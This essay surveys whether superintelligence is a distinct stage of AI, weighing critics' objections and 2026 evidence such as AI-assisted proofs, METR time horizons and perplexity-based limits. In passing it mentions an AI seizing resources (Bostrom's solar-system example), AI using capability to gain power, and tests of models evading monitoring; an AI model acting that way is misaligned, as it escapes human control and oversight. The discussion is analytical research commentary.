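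The limit on what humans can check supports a distinct stage in a different sense. Beyond it, people would have to act on work that none of them could judge, which would matter even if the machines improved smoothly. This change would come at different times in different fields, so it looks more like a series of boundaries than a single one. Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view from a different argument, suggesting that a series of large changes across science and technology may be a better picture than a single great step when AGI arrives.

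## The case against treating it as one stage

Some critics accept that AI will become far more capable but still reject superintelligence as a stage. They object that intelligence has no single scale, that machines have better equipment rather than better minds, that capability is not the same as power, that the human standard of comparison keeps changing, and that the term benefits the people who sell AI.

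### Intelligence may not be one scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, because intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't make squirrels more intelligent than people overall. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that every mind is specialised for its own surroundings, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

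The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of both. Nobody has a neutral way to list and weigh all these goals. For example, an AI might score 90 on one task and 10 on another, while a person scores 50 and 60. If the tasks count equally, the person averages 55 and the AI 50. If the first task counts for 60% and the second for 40%, the AI averages 58 and the person 54. Neither weighting is more correct, so there is no fact about which of them is more intelligent overall.

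Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligence and "savant" AI, which is superhuman at some tasks and far worse than people at others. Schneider classes current chatbots as savants and points out that developers would have to make them worse at some things to match a normal adult. She warns that anyone who expects humanlike AI to arrive first, as a sign that superintelligence is near, might be caught off guard.

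"Strange intelligence", the term Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer, also covers unevenness within a single task. Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to real features of the data that people can't see, which weakens critics' claim that such errors prove the programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, as optical illusions show. Bizarre mistakes and high IQ-test scores are therefore both poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and AI systems work differently.

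The best reply is that a system which is better at *every* task needs no scale, because it comes out ahead whatever the weights. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from Google DeepMind, show what this condition adds. In their main example, a firm needs both coding and writing, and its competence $L$ depends on the average skill of its members at each:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

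A coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, as does a writer with the reverse. Together they average 5 on both skills, which gives a competence of 5. An AI with a skill of 4 at each task would be more than twice as competent as either person but less competent than the pair. If an AI's skill were above 9 on both tasks, a team of such AIs would outperform any equally large team of these people, as long as the AIs coordinated at least as well, because a team's average can't exceed the skill of its best member. Imas and colleagues therefore require an ASI to exceed every human on both tasks and in coordination.

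Requiring an AI to beat people at every task avoids the need to weight the tasks, but the condition is hard to meet. If an AI had a 99% chance of beating people at each of 500 unrelated tasks, its chance of beating them at all 500 would be about 0.7%. Real abilities are related, so the true odds are better, but the condition is still demanding. Most definitions of ASI relax it to "virtually all" tasks, and then someone has to decide which exceptions matter, which means weighting the tasks again.

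Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) gave a gentler reply in a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which used the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. One mock argument was that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because largeness could mean height, weight or volume. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from AI Futures, the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, extends the analogy. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but both were plainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

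The parody shows that a quality can have many dimensions and still allow obvious comparisons, but not that AI will resemble the jet, which exceeds a person on every ordinary measure of size. The models of 2026 have uneven abilities, so they are more like the snake, which exceeds a person on only some measures.

### Better equipment or more intelligence

The advantages usually claimed for digital minds are speed, memory and exact copying, none of which is a new way of thinking. On this view, a superintelligence would think in the same ways as an ordinary mind, but with far greater capacity.

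Sceptics can pose a dilemma about a machine that finds an answer people can't. If it can explain the answer to a patient expert, the thought was within human reach after all. If nobody could follow the explanation even with unlimited time, it is hard to say what makes the answer intelligent rather than noise.

The dilemma is weak because it assumes unlimited time. A person reading one line of a proof per second, eight hours a day, would need about 950 years to read ten billion lines. Humans could follow such a proof in principle, but not in practice. A government deciding whether to act on it would be no better placed than if the reasoning were of a kind humans could not understand. The equipment objection may well be right about what a superintelligence would be, but it gives little reason to expect smaller effects.

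Better equipment could even create a sharper boundary than better thinking would. Imas and colleagues separate competence, which raises a firm's output at any size, from coordination, which determines how well it copes with growth. In their example, output per worker peaks at a "best size" of

$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1$$

where $\bar{y}_*$ is the average coordination of the members and $\phi = 1.75$ reflects the gains from dividing work. Coordination of 0.75, which is typical of the humans in the example, gives a best size of 6. At 0.97 it is about 57, and at 0.99 it is 174. From 1 upwards there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

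People probably can't reach that point, because their attention is limited and their ambitions differ. Copies of one model might, since they can share what they know directly and pursue the same objective. A group of copies above the threshold might grow in a way that no human organisation can, even if it performs no mental operation that people lack. That would be a real stage, but in how minds work together.

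AI has not reached superintelligence. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of language models failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and in which extra agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. Newer systems may do better, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

### Capability is not power

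Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most influential case against the idea of superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The effects of AI depend on power, the ability to change one's environment, and not on intelligence as such.
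2. People owe their power to their tools far more than to their biology.
3. AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.
4. AI has its benefits and harms when people deploy it, and organisations, habits and laws change slowly.
5. So no advance in a laboratory can start a new stage of history by itself.

They also argued that there are relatively few real tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. At other tasks, in their view, chance limits what anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They gave two testable examples, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

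Narayanan and Kapoor's restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), focuses mostly on premise 4. They divide the path from laboratory to society into four steps: better models, useful products, users who learn to work with them, and changes in organisations and law. Each step has its own speed limit. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system could not remove most of these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

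Premise 3 has drawn the sharpest criticism. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply posted on an online forum, objects that the comparison is true by construction, because if the unit is always "person plus AI", every gain by the AI counts as a gain for the person. Garfinkel and colleagues had already parodied this reasoning by arguing that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. The chess champion Garry Kasparov maintained for years after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 that a human with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human in such teams stopped contributing anything around 2013.

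Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess turned out this way, and explain it by the speed of computers. The reply is that speed was not what held people back in predicting the shapes of proteins, where AI has overtaken them, or in proving theorems, where it has found new results. The dispute would be easier to settle by applying Genewein and colleagues' idea of "human obsolescence" to one task at a time. The normal technology view is right to compare AI with people using AI on tasks where people still improve the results, as is common, but that comparison has no purpose on tasks where they don't.

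Premise 1 is harder to refute. Even according to the reply, the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent, though they hire people who are. An AI with money and permission to act could hire people too. So capability is not the same as power, but it can be used to gain power, and the distinction is reassuring only while people control how that happens.

AI Futures dispute premise 4, arguing that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the average hospital or court. They care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies can use a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor now grant part of this. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They rely on stronger defences against such attackers.

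The two camps disagree even about how fast adoption has been. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

The view's economic expectations held up well in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan report that in May the journalist Derek Thompson found average growth in American output, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. At the end of October, Imas and colleagues still saw no large effects on employment or market structure, though they noted leaner start-ups and flatter management.

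The expectations about what AI can do have fared worse. The prediction about forecasting is in doubt but not yet refuted. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public, trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%, and were on course to match them by mid-2027. The prediction about persuasion remains largely untested. In a 2025 study, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, but changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to harm themselves or give up their savings.

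The evidence is clearer in mathematics, where AI has proved results that had defeated specialists for years. The fields where it can far outperform people therefore extend beyond chess and similar games. The evidence from software is mixed. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-writers pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, so it included a lot of human specification. They also accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

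Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed most on self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought the field was "nowhere close" to it. By July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), was telling a machine-learning conference to take it seriously. He defended the normal technology view "unless and until" something like it causes a break. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and he hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement and the obstacles to adoption. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

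None of this refutes the core of the view, which is about AI's effects rather than its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of it. That is consistent, but it means that a year of remarkable proofs is hardly evidence against their view, just as a year of disappointing models would not have been evidence for it. The real test will come in fields where AI no longer needs people to direct it. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the debate to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. That goes a little too far, because a system could have all those abilities and still lack permission to act. But it does identify when comparing AI with "people using AI" would stop being informative.

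### A human baseline that moves

Even if the comparison is with people, it is unclear which people and what tools they may use. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human level a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because observers tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, as happened with chess. It is arguably unprincipled because it favours whatever humans find easy, whereas a standard based on dolphins' abilities could include echolocation, which every human would fail.

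Central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that the human performance AI is compared against also improves. People forecast elections better with better opinion polls and better training, and some of that training may come from research done with AI. Each advance in AI can therefore improve human performance as well as AI performance.

AI Futures draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Because people keep breaking the record for forecasting accuracy, they see no reason to place the final limit at today's best human teams. Around 1985 the political scientist Philip Tetlock began the first real study of forecasting skill, which led to the discovery of unusually accurate "superforecasters". Websites later combined many forecasts into better ones. An observer in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the limit, and an observer in 2010 might have said the same of individual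 superforecasters.

These conclusions are compatible. A rising human record is evidence that better performance is possible, and it is also a reason to specify the date and tools of the human performance when claiming that AI is ahead. Genewein and colleagues do this by limiting the experts in their definition to the technology of 2010.

The remaining objection, that any line across a continuum is arbitrary, is true but weak. The distinction between children and adults is useful even though no single day turns one into the other, and a country can set a voting age without believing that people change on that birthday. The vagueness does mean that no one could confidently name the day superintelligence arrived.

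A smooth rise in ability can also have abrupt effects. In one example from Imas and colleagues, AI agents keep the same skills while their coordination slowly improves from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve human specialists have jobs until coordination nears 0.85, when all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms and all twelve lose their jobs. In another example, AI improves inside a firm that also employs people, and the firm sheds its specialists gradually. These examples are illustrations, not forecasts, and small changes in the assumptions would move the thresholds.

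### Who gains from the word

Some critics treat the category of superintelligence as a political instrument, including James O'Sullivan in his essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). People who expect a machine that surpasses humans at everything may give more money, attention and authority to the few companies that promise to build it or make it safe.

The way the term was used in 2026 gives critics some support. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how President Trump proposed to the United Nations in September that frontier AI be renamed "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it, wins. The new name didn't change the technology, but it made an industry sound like a race with a single prize. Sinha thinks that fear of rogue machines and utopian hype both depend on faulty metaphors, and that such language misdirects public concern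 and gets in the way of good law.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace present debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, particularly Vinge's. They admire the novels but call it a scandal that the dream in them still shapes debate. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a related complaint that people keep reusing the term "artificial intelligence" for different things. She also objects to the underlying notion of intelligence, which she ties to race science and to the belief that a single number can capture a person's mental abilities.

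A motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from talking about fires, but fires are still a real danger. Garfinkel and colleagues parody this mistake with the argument that supersized machines must be impossible because people evolved to fear large creatures. People who talk about superintelligence also have different motives. Some of those who use the word most want to stop the technology, as the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* do, although a critic could answer that even a warning advertises how powerful the product is.

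A company selling an AI system has a motive to call it superintelligent, so its claim needs more evidence and deserves less trust than an outside test. Loose definitions add to the problem because the company can choose one that its product already meets. The political critique is therefore most persuasive when combined with the objection that the definitions are vague. It is much weaker as an argument that superintelligence could not exist.

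### What remains of the stage

Two of these objections rule out the common idea that every AI advances along a single scale, passing the human level on its way to superintelligence. Intelligence has no single scale, and a system could be superhuman in most of the fields that matter but unable to do something that a ten-year-old does easily. It is still possible that a system could beat people at everything, or at so nearly everything that the exceptions would be trivial on any sensible weighting.

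A new stage of AI would not necessarily bring a new stage of society at once, because capability is different from power. This holds only while people decide where to use AI and can still change their minds. It would no longer hold if AI improved itself too quickly for people to make those decisions, and it is already less reassuring about attackers, who don't wait for anyone's approval.

The other objections are reasons to revise the idea of a distinct stage, but they don't refute it. If the gain comes from equipment, the stage is better described by what groups of machines can do than by how well they think. If the human baseline changes, a claim that machines have reached the stage has to specify the people, tools and year used for comparison. And if the term "superintelligence" benefits those who sell the technology, they shouldn't be the ones who decide when the stage has been reached.

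## How far AI already exceeds people, and how this is measured

If the companies that sell AI should not decide when it has become superintelligent, outsiders need results they can check and measurements they can repeat. Both became available in 2026. The results came mostly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where AI now does things that whole research fields had failed to do for decades.

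### What AI proved in November 2026

**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which links the whole numbers to the primes:

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The formula works for complex numbers $s$ with a real part above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to every other $s$ except 1 itself. Apart from known zeros at the negative even numbers, the hypothesis places every zero of the function at a real part of exactly ½. This limits how irregular the primes can be. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\text{li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis implies, for $x$ above about 2,700,

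$$|\pi(x) - \text{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can miss by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He released it in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. The next day independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof checkers.

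A proof checker can't verify that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, so experts have to check that themselves, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result as a proof of the classical hypothesis, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

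On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of **VP ≠ VNP**, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The statement concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula written out in full has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both companies supplied Lean versions. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the theorem the year's most important result in his field so far.

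Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices, or tables of numbers, by the school method takes about $n^3$ operations. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. An AI-generated proof from OpenAI puts it at exactly 9/4, Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have proved it independently. A November paper added the harder half, a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. For $n$ = 10,000, $n^3$ is a trillion, $n^{2.37}$ is about three billion and $n^{2.25}$ is one billion. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be so large that a method with a lower exponent is slower on every matrix anyone would use.

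### What people contributed

People contributed most visibly to the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge says he began the search in an easier setting, then directed it to another where he might combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof was therefore joint work by an expert and an AI.

OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September, also relied on human work. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that everyone in the dispute over credit agrees the result built on an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI then spent at least $15 million on computing to produce a 166-page solution.

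Alessandro Maria Masullo had also shared a 900-page draft of a rival Riemann proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. According to Williams, they are still working through it. If it holds up, a person was able to solve the problem in the same year that AI did, and the AI's advantage was a matter of months. That would weaken the claim that no person could have done it, though it would not diminish what Claude did.

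The Riemann hypothesis had a special place in discussions of superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing material to prove it. After the announcement, longtime AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem the agreed "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. But the system that helped to prove it still lacks the breadth that nearly every definition of ASI requires. Either the warning was right and breadth will follow soon, or the problem was a worse indicator than people thought.

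Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has taken the first view more seriously than most of his colleagues. He wrote in September that the Singularity, the runaway change that Vinge predicted, has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still unloads his own dishwasher. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), he wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the new mathematics. This is unsurprising for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true and had already worked out many of its consequences.

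### Why mathematics suits AI

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning therefore requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this millions of times a day without being swayed by persuasive wording. In programming, a set of tests can do much the same.

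No such check exists for whether a model has chosen a promising research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two attempts by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to measure such judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated the latest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

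Automatic checking also lets people accept a proof that nobody has understood. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it passed 250,000 pages before Alpöge dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. If nobody understood a 250,000-page argument for a new tax system, it would be nearly worthless, because there would be no proof checker to verify it and its length would be a reason to distrust it.

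Nobody knows how far skill in fields where answers can be checked carries over to other fields. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Some transfer is plausible, since a model that has learned to find its own mistakes in a proof might also find them in a business plan. But METR's two tests suggest the transfer so far is partial.

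### Time horizons

Mathematical results are hard to place on a scale, because each famous problem is difficult in its own way. METR's time horizon puts many tasks on one scale by using the time a skilled person needs for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Researchers first estimate how long a human expert takes over every task. They then run the AI on the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. One way to write such a curve is

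$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $k$ sets how steeply success falls off, and $h$ is the time horizon, the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Suppose that $h$ is 8 hours and $k$ is 1. The AI then succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works. It may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

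The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

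The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that people often fail are harder than the times from successful attempts indicate.

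Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons can double rapidly for a while because longer tasks in that range are not much harder.

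The strongest disagreement is about what the horizon means for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from test scores with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from the projections, which convert scores on one index into hours on another. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones. Real tasks come with vague instructions, missing files and colleagues who have changed their minds, and a test with checkable answers has to leave most of that out.

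### Choosing experiments

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI models decide which experiments to run, a kind of judgement that matters a great deal for self-improvement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent did all the programming, so that coding skill would not affect the comparison. They also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

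Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the experts' best attempts. If the best expert needed 100 hours on a given chip, the model would have needed about 43. Efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

*TasteVal* suggests that AI already chooses experiments better than good human researchers, which bears directly on whether scarce chips would hold back an intelligence explosion. The result has limited generality, because it covers only eight problems and efficiency can be compared only on problems whose results can be scored. The same model was only borderline at METR's task of designing a useful test, where people had to judge the result.

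### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

Time horizons need hundreds of tasks and many paid testers, and models soon outgrow them. Pretraining loss needs only a body of text the model has not seen. The model reads it one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probability $p_i$ that it gave to the token that actually came next:

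$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4, which means the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gives the same tokens ½, ½ and ¼ has a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

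On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they understood their models and could monitor them better (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. His proposal contributed to a wider OpenAI proposal for limits on superintelligence.

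He also published the scores of OpenAI's models, which run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to under 0.8 for the newest. These are logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity itself can't be below 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.2 while the models went from fluent conversation to solving open problems in mathematics. Small differences in loss can evidently accompany large differences in ability, and nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

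Loss captures improvements in algorithms as well as in hardware, whereas a limit on computing power would miss the algorithmic ones. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Loss also helps predict how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) acknowledges in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

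Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and he published this reply to Pachocki on 4 December. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which happens afterwards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
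|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet have nearly equal loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most. He also warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

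A company could also make its scores look worse on purpose. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* describes an extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to any token containing one. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Ivanov estimates how much progress perplexity fails to capture. He took 19 open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group rose by 13.3. The ratio is 52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The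 slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Both sides can accept this estimate. It confirms Kaplan's objection that loss misses about half of AI progress, but halving the speed of that progress would still be a very large effect for a single measure. Kaplan wants to keep sharing loss data, but for limits he prefers a score of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research.

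### The forecasting record

Forecasts offer an indirect test of how well people understand AI progress. If AI regularly does things much sooner than informed people expect, they are probably wrong about some part of it. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and the superforecasters were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

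Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, and models reached 94% by September.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came too late for his review but fits the pattern. Williams notes that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward, would be solved before the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

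These misses are not fully independent, because one unexpected advance in reinforcement learning could have caused most of them. They also concern test scores, theorems and sales. Naam's figures show the opposite error for work inside companies, where the scenario *AI 2027* implied task lengths more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google observed. So forecasters seem to have been too cautious about what AI can do on well-defined problems, and some of the boldest have been too confident about how soon it will do whole jobs.

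### A threshold or a slope

A threshold would appear in these measures as a jump, or as growth that keeps getting faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis found acceleration in three of four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a single jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast.

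OpenAI's pretraining loss bends later and more sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely fell in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while reinforcement learning greatly increased ability. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on its own program code and newer models train more on code. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference to his results, though he tested other models.

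The broader indices of ability don't bend where the loss curve does. On 5 December METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers (summarised in Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The important dispute is over what caused the latest acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied the company and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing AI research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning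 that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. Self-improvement should produce repeated increases, which neither company has had so far.

That explanation can't apply to the fall in OpenAI's loss, because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. But larger models or better training text could have caused the fall without any self-improvement.

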